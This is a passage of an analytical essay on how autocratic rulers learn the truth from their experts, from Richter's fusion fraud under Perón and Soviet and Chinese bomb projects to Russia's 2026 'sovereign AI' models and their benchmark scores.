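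Richter arrived in 1948, when Argentina was recruiting German-speaking scientists and engineers, and offered to develop controlled nuclear fusion for Perón. Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei merge, as they do in the Sun, but the nuclei repel one another and merge readily only at tens of millions of degrees. Nobody had produced a controlled fusion reaction. Richter said he could do it with cheap materials and a fairly small machine, which would have put Argentina ahead of the United States and the Soviet Union.

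After a fire in his first laboratory, which he blamed on sabotage, Richter obtained a site on Huemul Island, in a lake near the Andean town of Bariloche. Perón paid for large buildings there. The island's remoteness kept out spies but also Argentine physicists who could have challenged him, and Richter was the only person with the standing to judge his own claims.

In February 1951 Richter interpreted a reading from his apparatus as proof of fusion. A technician suggested that a photographic plate had slipped, but Richter would not repeat the experiment to check. On March 24 Perón told the press that Argentina had carried out thermonuclear reactions under controlled conditions. He predicted that people would one day buy energy in half-litre bottles, like milk, and he gave Richter a medal.

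Physicists abroad disbelieved Richter's result and ridiculed it. Hymans, who calls Richter part con man and part madman, writes that Perón realised his mistake only after this ridicule. Yet the funding continued for well over a year. Perón had staked his reputation on the result, and he could dismiss the mockery as envy. The delay also fits the soft budget constraint.

Officials' doubts about Richter finally reached Perón in 1952. Colonel Enrique González, who oversaw the project, lost confidence in Richter and left his post. His successor, the naval officer Pedro Iraolagoitía, visited the island and also became suspicious. Neither was a nuclear physicist, but both could see that Richter kept changing his plans and had produced little. Perón agreed to send a commission of experts, and the government called the young physicist José Antonio Balseiro home from Manchester to join it.

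The commission spent several days on the island in September 1952. Richter set off loud discharges in his reactor and claimed that his instruments were recording nuclear reactions, but the visitors' own radiation detectors registered nothing. Balseiro also found that Richter's electric arc could heat the gas to perhaps 100,000 degrees, while the fusion he claimed required temperatures hundreds of times higher. Perón had two more physicists review the findings, and they agreed with the commission. The government closed the project in November.

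The commission thus settled in a few days, with independent instruments, a question that had stayed open for years while Perón relied on Richter's word. Balseiro could do his calculation without access to Richter's secrets, because every fusion reactor has to meet the same physical conditions. An AI laboratory's claims are harder to rule out by calculation, since nobody has a formula for the minimum computing power a given ability requires. But outsiders could check those claims with secret tests, as the commission checked Richter's with radiation detectors.

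Perón did not punish Balseiro for giving him the bad news. In 1955, while Perón was still in office, Balseiro became the head of a new physics institute at Bariloche, now named after him. Balseiro had been judging someone else's work and had promised no results himself.

Historians disagree about whether Richter knew that his claims were false. If he believed them, he misled Perón without lying, and threatening to punish liars would not have prevented it.

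### Hymans's comparison of bomb projects

The programmes in Iraq, Libya and Argentina all failed, so they cannot show whether successful programmes reported more honestly. Hymans compared a wider set of countries. By his count, all seven that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's outcome was still open when he wrote in 2012.

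If chance alone had decided which ten of the 17 projects succeeded, all seven early ones would have been among them with a probability of about 0.6 percent, or under 2 percent if Iran counted as a success. So something probably changed, even though building a bomb should have become easier as knowledge of nuclear technology spread.

Hymans attributes the change mainly to management. In his view, scientists work well when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. States with strong professional civil services tend to do this. In what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where officials depend on the ruler's personal favour, leaders interfere at will and try to drive scientists with greed and fear. The scientists then lose their sense of professional duty and learn to avoid attention and shift blame,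 so rulers who push harder for a bomb often make less progress.

Other explanations fit the pattern. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), argues that Hymans dismissed the leaders' determination too quickly. The United States built its bomb during a world war, while Brazil's need for one declined as its security improved. A government losing interest in a project is different from its scientists being unable to complete it. Fuhrmann also notes that the United States, which ran the most efficient project, scored lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on Hymans's index of government capacity. Hymans replied that the index was crude and that he put little weight on it.

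Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, interprets the Iraqi evidence differently. Saddam largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who kept his staff from sharing information and insisted on an unproven component for the electromagnetic method instead of the design that had worked for others. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and industry. Yet the same regime succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. The Survey Group credits much of that success to Kamil, who also threatened the nuclear scientists, so bullying alone cannot explain their lack of progress.

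Kampani thinks the main problem is that political leaders lack the knowledge to judge their experts. In his view, good institutions help more by having other specialists vet the work than by restraining the leader, and secret programmes avoid such vetting. His argument is close to Braut-Hegghammer's, and it fits the reporting record better than Hymans's does. Jafar's team had considerable freedom when it hid its failure from Saddam, as did Richter when he made his claim to Perón. Freedom from interference may improve research, but it does not by itself make scientists tell the ruler when the research is going badly.

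### Success under Stalin and Mao

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Fuhrmann calls its project the second most efficient in history. Yet Stalin was a personalist dictator by any definition, and far more murderous than Perón. Hymans answers by quoting the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists kept much of their autonomy even as the police state took over the project. The Soviet Union also had a strong bureaucracy and, unlike Iraq, a large community of able physicists, some of whom later used their standing to warn of nuclear war.

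Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, was the political chief of the Soviet bomb project, and he could check his scientists in ways Saddam could not. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which Beria could compare with what his physicists told him. He could also use their experiments to test whether the Americans had planted false information. Only a few scientists knew about the stolen documents, so most could not adjust their results to match. Although the physicists thought they could make a better bomb, the first Soviet one closely followed the American design because copying something that had already worked was safer for everyone.

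Beria also had experts review one another's work, and physicists later recalled that he had chosen replacements in advance for some of the project's leaders. By one account, on the day of the test he telephoned a physicist who had watched an American nuclear explosion in 1946 and asked whether this one looked the same, or whether the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was deceiving him. Such stories come largely from memoirs and may be exaggerated, but Beria clearly did not rely on any one person's account.

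Kamil set Iraqi scientists against one another too, and Hymans counts this among Kamil's worst mistakes because it made them repeat work that others had finished. The Iraqis were competing for favour in a small community under impossible deadlines, whereas Soviet reviewers were numerous and expert enough to find one another's errors, and Beria could judge them against the stolen design. Rival experts probably help a ruler only if they gain from being right rather than from winning the project for themselves.

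Espionage could help a ruler in the same way if his AI laboratory were trying to match a foreign model, because he could compare the laboratory's results with the foreign developer's. It would help little if the laboratory claimed to have found an entirely new method. Richter made that kind of claim about his fusion reactor, and Perón had no foreign success to compare it with.

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, after a famine and despite Mao Zedong's disruptive rule. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, a skilled political survivor who shielded the scientists from interference. He also argues that the party was divided, and that the project did well while officials around Liu Shaoqi, who favoured orderly administration, had more power, but struggled when Mao's faction grew stronger.

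Kampani doubts that this rescues the theory. Politicians interfered more in China's bomb project than in Iraq's, he says, yet China succeeded. Hymans blames Mao's politics for the problems with China's submarine-launched missile, but the missile still took nearly two decades in the more orderly period after Mao. Hymans replies, reasonably, that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people can overcome. But this makes his theory harder to refute, since one can usually find an exceptional person behind an unexpected success.

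The debate about China also concerns interference more than candour. It shows that a protector can help scientists do good work under a personalist ruler, but not whether Nie told Mao about every delay. A protector who shields scientists from the ruler's anger could also hide their failures from him. Once China had a working bomb, Mao no longer had to rely on reports to know that the programme had succeeded. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, revealed a failure in the same way. It largely fizzled, although American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that the country already had one or two working weapons.

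## What scientists told Hitler, Soviet leaders and Chinese officials about danger

A ruler can test a bomb to see whether his scientists have succeeded, but he cannot safely test a report of danger, so he has to decide whether to believe it. Historians and journalists have documented several cases in which scientists in autocracies knew or believed that something might go catastrophically wrong. Of these regimes, only Hitler's Germany was clearly a personalist autocracy. Three men shared power in Moscow in 1954, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues were later strong enough to remove him, and scholars disagree about Xi Jinping's China.

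### Germany, 1942

In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear research, briefed Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, in Berlin. Speer (1970), in *Inside the Third Reich*, recalls that Heisenberg complained about a lack of money and said that America probably had a head start. When Speer asked about a bomb, Heisenberg replied that nothing in theory prevented building one, but that production would take at least two years even with full support. Speer offered to build cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear experiments, as large as the American ones. Heisenberg said that the Germans lacked experience and should begin with a small one.

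A few weeks later the physicists asked for several hundred thousand marks, small amounts of steel and nickel, and some buildings. Speer was annoyed that they wanted so little and suggested one or two million marks. By his own figures, the army had spent 550 million marks on a large rocket between 1937 and 1940. That autumn the physicists told him a bomb would take three or four years, and he gave up on building one.

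On June 23, Speer told Hitler about the briefing. He says he kept his account very short because Hitler tended to push fantastic projects by making senseless demands. Hitler heard more glowing reports from his photographer, Heinrich Hoffmann, who was friendly with the post office minister, who sponsored a separate nuclear laboratory.

Speer also writes that he asked Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was plainly not delighted that the Earth under his rule might turn into "a glowing star". Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but he thought he would not live to see it.

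Speer does not say who told Hitler of this possibility, so it could have been Speer himself or Hoffmann. The danger was not real in this form, because ordinary rock and air contain far too little fissionable material to sustain such a reaction. The idea had no visible effect on policy, since Speer attributes the end of the bomb project to time and cost.

Speer's account may be unreliable. The Nuremberg court sentenced him to 20 years for war crimes and crimes against humanity, and he wrote much of the memoir secretly in prison. It suited him to appear as a sober manager among amateurs. He contradicts himself, writing that Germany might have had a bomb in 1945 if it had given up all its other projects, and soon afterwards that 1947 was the earliest possible date. He says that nuclear fission comes up only once, briefly, in some 2,200 recorded points from his meetings with Hitler. That fits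 his claim that he said little, but he gives no source for the "glowing star". The passage is better evidence of how Speer remembered Hitler's conversation than of a formal warning.

The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats the briefing as decisive, while *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes it as confirming an earlier decision to give the work low priority. In both accounts, officials relied on the physicists' estimate that a bomb would come too late.

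### Honest doubt or fear of a promise

Much of the evidence suggests that the physicists believed their own estimate. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) quotes a letter from October 1941 in which Heisenberg, writing to a friend and with no minister to persuade, said it was "imagination run wild" to think of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction.

In August 1945 British officers secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine other German scientists, held at Farm Hall, an English manor, as they learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. Bernstein and Cassidy print extracts in *Bomb Apologetics*. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the bomb was nuclear. He admitted that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, then improvised an answer. Splitting all the atoms in about a kilogram takes roughly 80 rounds of doubling. He thought a neutron travelled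 about 6 centimetres per round in a random direction, so he made the radius of the uranium 6 × √80, or 54 centimetres. He put the weight at about a ton, but a ball of that size would weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. Someone who reasoned this way could sincerely have told Speer that a bomb was far off, but Heisenberg's colleague Otto Hahn reminded him that he had once given a figure of 50 kilograms.

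The same recordings contain a hint of fear. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists "wouldn't have had the moral courage" to ask the government to employ 120,000 men. He was describing a reluctance to make a huge demand, and presumably to answer for it, rather than doubt about the physics. Doubt also doesn't explain why they asked for so little for their reactor, since Heisenberg said he had been absolutely convinced that they could build one. They may have had no use for more money, as Speer concluded. Honest doubt probably explains the long timetable, and fear may have contributed to the small request.

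Bernstein and Cassidy reject another explanation, which the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave at Farm Hall, that the scientists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. In 1940 von Weizsäcker had himself suggested a bomb fuel to the army's weapons bureau. This caution did not harm Heisenberg's career under Hitler, and in 1942 he moved to Berlin to prepare an experimental reactor.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1954

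In March 1954 four leading Soviet nuclear physicists, including Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, gave their rulers a much plainer warning. Yuri Smirnov, a former bomb designer, and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe it in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). The physicists wrote that one hydrogen bomb could destroy every residential building within 10 to 15 kilometres and that defence was practically impossible. They said about 100 such bombs would make life impossible across the whole globe, so mankind faced "an enormous threat of the termination of all life on Earth".

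This contradicted the official doctrine that socialism would win any future war. The physicists put it in a draft article attacking President Eisenhower's proposal to share nuclear material for peaceful purposes, which perhaps made the claim easier for Soviet leaders to accept. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, who had helped write the article, sent it to Khrushchev, the party leader, on April 1, with copies to Georgy Malenkov, the head of government, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Malyshev suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who were well known abroad and did not work on the bomb.

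Malenkov had already said something similar in a speech on March 12, when he warned that a new world war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". According to TIME's *Facing the Facts*, this was news to Soviet citizens, whose leaders had always told them that war would destroy only capitalism. Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him for it, and in April he retreated, saying that an atomic attack by the West would cause capitalism to collapse. One or both of his rivals presumably vetoed the physicists' article too. At a party meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev called Malenkov's original statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov said that if everyone were going to die in a war, it would be better to hand out coffins now. Malenkov lost his post the next month.

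Smirnov and Zubok think Malenkov probably knew before he spoke what the physicists were going to say. But the physicists' draft mentions a second American announcement of a hydrogen bomb explosion, which suggests that they finished it about two weeks after his speech. Malenkov could also have reached the same conclusion from foreign news, since reports that an American test had forced the evacuation of people in the Pacific broke the day before he spoke. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, discusses the speech alongside a letter of March 9 in which Winston Churchill told Eisenhower of his fears for London.

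Khrushchev accepted the idea once it no longer helped a rival. In 1956 the party replaced its doctrine that a new world war was inevitable with "peaceful coexistence". Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists had convinced him. But Eisenhower had also made a special effort to warn the Soviet leaders about fallout at the 1955 Geneva summit, so the physicists' paper was at most one influence among several. Kurchatov remained scientific director until he died in 1960.

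The physicists also exaggerated the danger, which scientists can do as easily as they overstate breakthroughs. Von Hippel (2022) reports in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that governments had exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere by 1980. That equals about 29 bombs of the size that the United States tested on March 1, 1954. A war would have been far deadlier than tests in remote places over several decades, but the tests did so little to threaten life as a whole that 100 such bombs would hardly have ended it.

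### Sakharov and fallout, 1957–1963

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write against American plans for a "clean" bomb with little fallout. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov treated the request as more than propaganda and calculated how many people such a bomb would kill.

Even a clean bomb releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which enters all living things and has a half-life of 5,700 years. Sakharov assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of disease in proportion to its size. Von Hippel reports that Sakharov expected 50 megatons of tests to harm about 40 people a year at first, in a future population of 30 billion. The yearly number halves every 5,700 years, so the eventual total is 40 × 5,700 ÷ 0.693, or about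 330,000 people, which is 6,600 per megaton. *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) estimates the toll from all the radioactivity of a one-megaton explosion at about 10,000 people.

Sakharov's estimate has held up well. Scaled to the 440 megatons that governments eventually exploded, it implies serious harm to about 3 million people. Von Hippel, using modern dose and risk figures, gets between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov set the risk of cancer too low, but he also assumed a larger future population, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

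Doctors will never be able to tell these victims apart from the many people who fall ill for other reasons, so Sakharov would have risked no blame by staying silent. He spoke up anyway, and wrote that scientists' consciences should not distinguish between the suffering of their contemporaries and that of people not yet born.

Khrushchev personally approved the publication of Sakharov's articles in June 1958, after discussing them twice with Kurchatov. He had announced a halt to Soviet tests that March, and the articles made an American weapon look bad. Sakharov had less success when he asked for limits on the Soviet programme. He proposed waiting at least a year before new tests, redesigning bombs so the armed forces could deploy them without testing, and investing in computers to replace explosions with calculations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces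 his argument that delaying a test ban could cause hundreds of thousands or even millions of new casualties. The Soviet Union nevertheless resumed testing that autumn, before pausing again.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists at the Kremlin that tests would resume. Only Sakharov openly objected. He sent Khrushchev a note saying that new tests would "seriously jeopardize the test ban negotiations, the cause of disarmament, and world peace". Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues for meddling in politics and, by Sakharov's account, said he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to such people. The quoted part of the note concerns diplomacy, on which Khrushchev considered himself the better judge, not the deaths Sakharov had calculated.

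Sakharov then worked hard on the test series, including the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded on October 30. By his own estimate for a clean bomb, the carbon-14 alone from that explosion would eventually harm about 330,000 people. In 1962 he tried and failed to stop another test, which he considered technically pointless, and he wept at his desk.

He succeeded in 1963. Talks on a test ban had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow, and he urged the government to accept a ban on all tests except those underground. This removed the obstacle, and the leadership agreed. Von Hippel also credits the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and worldwide protests against fallout.

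Sakharov kept his post through all these disputes. The authorities removed him from secret work only in July 1968, when they declared him politically unreliable, according to sakharov.space. By then he had made his views public in an essay that foreign newspapers published.

### A new coronavirus, December 2019 to January 2020

The Soviet physicists warned of possible future harm, but Chinese laboratories had evidence of an outbreak already under way. On December 24, 2019, doctors in Wuhan took fluid from the lungs of a 65-year-old deliveryman with pneumonia and sent it to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. By December 27 the company had found a coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese news organisation Caixin,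 reports that the company telephoned the doctors instead of sending them its results. A larger company, BGI, finished sequencing another sample by December 29 and found a new virus about 80 percent similar to the SARS virus.

The public first heard of the danger because a third company wrongly reported that a patient had SARS itself. On December 30 Li Wenliang and several other Wuhan doctors passed this result to friends and colleagues, and their messages spread online. The false result may have spread so quickly because doctors already feared SARS. The authorities punished Li and others for "spreading rumors", and Li died of COVID-19 weeks later.

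On January 1 an official of the provincial health commission telephoned a company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan, destroy those it had and report any future results to the authorities. Two days later the National Health Commission in Beijing forbade institutions to publish anything about the disease without approval. U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* reproduces the full order, which required laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them "on the spot".

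The commission said it acted because the samples might contain a highly dangerous pathogen, which only approved laboratories should handle. Chinascope summarises a similar account, in which unauthorised laboratories could also send their samples to a disease-control centre for storage. Biological safety could plausibly explain collecting the samples, but not the ban on publishing results.

The central health authorities learned a good deal early on. Vision Medicals shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences in Beijing. A team from Beijing reached Wuhan on December 31 and quickly heard about the laboratory results, one of its members told a Chinese newspaper, according to The Japan Times (2020). The national commission itself issued the order of January 3. Local officials may still have withheld information from Beijing. Ray Yip, who founded the American disease-control agency's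 office in China, told ABC News' *Toxic* that they were trying "to save their skin", and the report adds that they remembered the dismissals after SARS.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, identified the virus by January 5 and reported directly to the national commission, warning that it resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. The next day China's disease-control centre began an internal emergency response, but the public heard nothing of his warning. On January 11 the Wuhan authorities still said they had no evidence of transmission between people. Zhang published the genome that day without permission, and the commission shared it with the World Health Organization the day after. ABC News counts him among the early victims of the authorities' response.

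On January 20, 24 days after Vision Medicals' finding, the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan's lockdown followed within days. Xi later said he had given instructions about the outbreak at a meeting of party leaders on January 7, but the government has not published what his officials had told him by then. The record shows that the national health bureaucracy knew much more than it told the public, but not whether it also kept Xi uninformed.

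### What helped a warning get through

Sakharov appealed to the same leadership several times while his expertise and rank hardly changed, which makes the outcomes useful to compare. The leadership accepted his advice in 1958, when he criticized an American weapon, and in 1963, when he offered a way out of stalled negotiations. It rejected his advice when he asked it to give up tests that it wanted. Whether it listened seems to have depended on whether the warning served something Khrushchev already wanted. A ruler would similarly find it easier to accept a warning about a foreign AI model than the same warning about his own.

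The scientists' numbers mattered less. Sakharov's were remarkably accurate but did not stop the tests of 1961 and 1962. The physicists of 1954 used a figure that was far too alarming, yet Khrushchev eventually accepted their general view. Numbers may still have helped Sakharov's articles by giving Khrushchev an argument that foreign scientists could check.

A scientist's standing seems to have protected him more than it persuaded his ruler. Sakharov could contradict Khrushchev in public and keep his job, while the Wuhan authorities punished Li, an ordinary doctor, for a private message. A direct channel to those in power also helped but was not enough. Zhang's report to the national commission prompted a response within a day, whereas Khrushchev rejected a note directly from Sakharov. Speer could speak to Hitler directly but chose to say almost nothing.

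All these cases have a selection problem, because warnings that nobody wrote down left no record. Suppose 100 scientists notice a danger, ten write to the ruler and five get a hearing. A historian who found all ten letters might conclude that half of such scientists get a hearing, although only 5 percent of those who noticed the danger did. People who warned their rulers and later became famous are also more likely to leave memoirs, and Khrushchev's jellyfish remark comes from Sakharov's memoirs.

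Some records also disappear. Birrell reports in *New evidence of how Beijing covered up outbreak* that the fuller Chinese version of Caixin's investigation is no longer online. Vision Medicals gave its first result to the hospital by telephone, so historians know about that warning only because people later chose to talk about it.

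## Outside tests of state AI laboratories' claims

Outsiders can already test much of what laboratories say publicly about AI, though historians may wait decades for records of what rulers heard in private. Anyone who can download a model can rerun its benchmarks and look for signs of how its makers built it. A finding is firm if the developer's own documents confirm it or anyone can repeat the test, and weaker if it depends on one tester's word. An anonymous accusation that the developer denies is unproven.

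### Russian models and Chinese weights

In April 2026 Putin called for globally competitive Russian models with "a maximal level of sovereignty", according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. He said Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of development so that Russian engineers could control every parameter. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) adds that the companies were to do this without relying on foreign algorithm libraries.

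A developer can borrow a foreign model's architecture, or design, and train a new model from scratch. It can also take the foreign model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what a model learned in training, and continue training from there. Taking the weights saves far more work, but much of the new model's knowledge then comes from the foreign laboratory.

Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested the main Russian models in 2026 and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba (bne IntelliNews, *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, 2026). The other models came from the technology company Yandex, T-Bank, the telephone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries.

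The finding is firm for most of these models because their developers say the same. Yandex wrote in its documentation that it had started training with Qwen's weights instead of random numbers, and that this made training its Alice model about ten times faster. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) traces the T-Bank and MTS models to successive generations of Qwen through the companies' own technical pages. T-Bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90 percent of the cost, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Only the conclusion about the Wildberries model depends on the newspaper's test.

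The engineers therefore hid very little, since a minister could have learned where the weights came from by reading Yandex's documentation for programmers. Company heads may be less open when the issue is whether a model can be called "sovereign". Respublica, a Lithuanian outlet hostile to the Kremlin, reports that Sber's head, German Gref, publicly accused Yandex in July 2026 of merely fine-tuning Qwen, and that Yandex denied it. Yandex's documentation had already named Qwen, so if this lone report is right, the company may have been objecting to the term "fine-tuning", which usually means a small amount of extra training.

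GigaChat has the best claim to be Russian. Sber says it trains the model from scratch, but Kuteynikov and Popovets note that its engineers describe the architecture as modelled on that of China's DeepSeek, with a Qwen-style component in the latest version. The Moscow Times (2025) had already reported that an earlier version, GigaChat MAX, used DeepSeek's code. Outsiders can compare GigaChat's weights with those of foreign models only for the versions that Sber has published.

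### How the law came to fit the models

The draft AI law that the digital ministry had published in March met the same problem as Putin's demand. *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan*, a report by Ukraine's United24 Media that relays The Moscow Times, says the state oil company Rosneft called the plan to develop AI in isolation from the rest of the world technically unworkable. Rosneft said Russia lacked both the computing power and enough suitable text in Russian. Several business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, pointed out that no existing Russian model met the criteria for sovereignty.

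This was bad news about something the president had asked for a week earlier, and the companies delivered it in writing. They had good reason to speak up. Rosneft might have had to use poor models, and its business does not depend on selling AI. Its head, Igor Sechin, is also close to Putin and could presumably object without much risk. A laboratory that had promised to build the models would have had very different incentives.

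By June the government had given way and dropped its planned ban on foreign models, CNews reported. The rewritten bill had two categories, "sovereign", which Sber's model fitted, and "national", which Yandex's fitted, according to SecurityLab. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that a model counts as sovereign only if a Russian company develops it and controls it throughout its life, whereas a national model may contain foreign open-source components. The state can require its own information systems to use only models from these two categories.

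Putin signed the law in July. The government had listened to its critics, but it had also met a target by changing what counted as success. A ruler could later be misled if an official tells him that Russia has several "national" models and he takes the word in its ordinary sense.

On November 26 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, promised that Russia would register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027, Profile reported. This is an odd promise if only Sber qualifies. Another company could train a model from scratch by then, or Sber could register two versions of GigaChat. The rules could also be loose enough to admit a model that began as Qwen. The government had not yet adopted those rules when Kuteynikov and Popovets wrote in October.

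Under the proposed scheme, developers would disclose how a model works, and accredited laboratories would test its answers and try to get round its safeguards. The planned benchmark measures agreement with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", so a model could pass it even if it were bad at mathematics or programming. The digital ministry would make the final decision, so the minister who has promised two sovereign models would also decide which models qualify.

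### GigaChat's scores

In June 2025 the AI writer Jack Clark looked at the scores that GigaChat's developers had published. He found that the open versions did significantly worse than models such as Qwen 2.5, while the closed versions' scores seemed "wildly high" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 417*). On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the open model scored 0.378 (about 62 problems solved) and the closed one 0.87 (about 143).

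A gap of this size does not show that anyone cheated, because a company often keeps its larger and better-trained model private, and further training can greatly improve a model's programming. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so its questions can easily get into training data, and outsiders cannot examine a closed model's training to check whether they did. The open model's mediocre score is fairly reliable, but no outsider has confirmed the closed model's high score, and Clark's suspicion of it is reasonable.

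Novaya Gazeta Europe also found that GigaChat failed at fairly basic tasks. This is weaker evidence than its finding about Qwen, because any model fails at some simple tasks and a newspaper can choose which ones to try. A leaderboard that gives every model the same questions is a fairer test. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that the Russian models they traced to Qwen are absent from the international leaderboards and rank well outside the top ten on two Russian ones, including one that the industry itself backs.

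Customers' choices provide another comparison. Yandex's models handled only 54 percent of the text on the company's cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen handled 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and an open model from the American company OpenAI 7.5 percent. If all of Yandex's models had started from Qwen's weights, Qwen and models built on it would account for as much as 75 percent of the total. These figures are a rough guide to quality, because low prices and easy payment explain part of the demand for Chinese models. But they come from Yandex, which had no reason to exaggerate its rivals' share.

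### Three countries and six months

In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's deputy at Sber, said it was an achievement that Russia was one of seven countries with home-grown AI (Bryanski 2025, *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*). By the following May, Putin had said that only three countries could develop their own models for sensitive uses such as government and defence (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). In July Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information committee in Russia's lower house, named the three as China, the United States and Russia.

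The smaller number is wrong on any ordinary reading, because France's Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute have also trained language models from scratch, and governments could use those models for sensitive work. The claim was more flattering when Putin made it than when the country's leading laboratory did, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether an adviser gave him the smaller number or he chose it himself.

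The same laboratory has been fairly candid about how far behind Russia is, although its message varies with the audience.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | What he said about Russian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vedyakhin, Sber | November 2025, interview with Reuters | Russia will struggle to match the leaders' computing power, and the gap will probably grow |
| Vedyakhin, Sber | June 2026, interview with Reuters | A Russian-built model will at first be slower and "not as smart" as leading rivals |
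| Vedyakhin, Sber | 2026, interview at a Chinese AI exhibition | "We are not playing catch-up" |
| Gref, Sber | September 2026, Sber's technology conference | About six months behind Chinese models, and the lag will probably last |
| Anton Frolov, Sber | October 2026, interview with the state broadcaster Vesti | About six months behind Chinese models and 12 behind the best American ones |
| Shadaev, digital minister | November 2026, industry forum | Six to eight months behind the leading models |

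Vedyakhin's boast and his admission in June each suited the people he was talking to. He made the boast to a Chinese technology outlet while Sber was showing its products, according to a-ai.ru, the website of a Russian AI industry alliance. The admission was also part of a sales pitch, because he went on to say that the model would match the buyer's values.

The last two rows matter more. Vesti quoted a Sber executive who put the lag behind the best American models at about a year. Seven weeks later, Prime quoted the minister, Shadaev, who is one level closer to Putin and put the lag behind the leading models at six to eight months. Shadaev may have been thinking of Chinese models or using a different test, but one would also expect a shorter estimate if figures became more favorable as they were reported up to Putin.

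No outsider has confirmed any of these figures, and a lag in months is easy to understate. The lag is the time since the leader first reached a model's current score. Suppose the leader has gained three points a month, and a Russian model scores 50, which the leader reached 12 months ago. If contamination adds nine points, the Russian model scores 59, which the leader reached nine months ago, so the measured lag is three months too short. Easy tests also shrink the measured lag, because the leader's score stops rising once it answers nearly everything correctly, while other models' scores continue to rise.

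The admissions are still evidence that people in a personalist autocracy sometimes report weakness. BFM.ru reported in September 2026 that Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with Gref that developing AI in Russia was very difficult. None of these men seems to have suffered for saying so, and Putin publicly thanked Gref in November.

Sber's executives could also blame others for the lag. Gref gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason, and Frolov said the Americans had in effect monopolised advanced AI chips. This fits the experiment in which Americans reported trouble differently when they could shift the blame, although no such effect was detected among Koreans. The explanation is largely true, since export controls bar Russia from advanced Western chips. It also supports requests for more money and hardware. No Sber executive has publicly said that the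 laboratory made poor technical choices, which would have been a much more damaging admission.

### Working systems on show

At the April 2026 meeting, Putin also tried to improve the reports he gets. According to www1.ru, he ordered agency heads to stop sending formal replies and to show working systems every year. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) describes the order as requiring them to report publicly and demonstrate specific solutions.

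A demonstration can show that a system exists, which a written report cannot, but it is a poor measure of how well the system works. Suppose a model can complete 70 percent of a ministry's tasks. Laboratory staff can rehearse ten tasks, drop the three that fail and show the minister one of the others. If they can also restart the model without the minister noticing, a task it completes only 70 percent of the time will be completed within three attempts 97 percent of the time. If a visitor instead chose ten tasks and allowed one attempt at each, the model would complete all ten less than 3 percent of the time.

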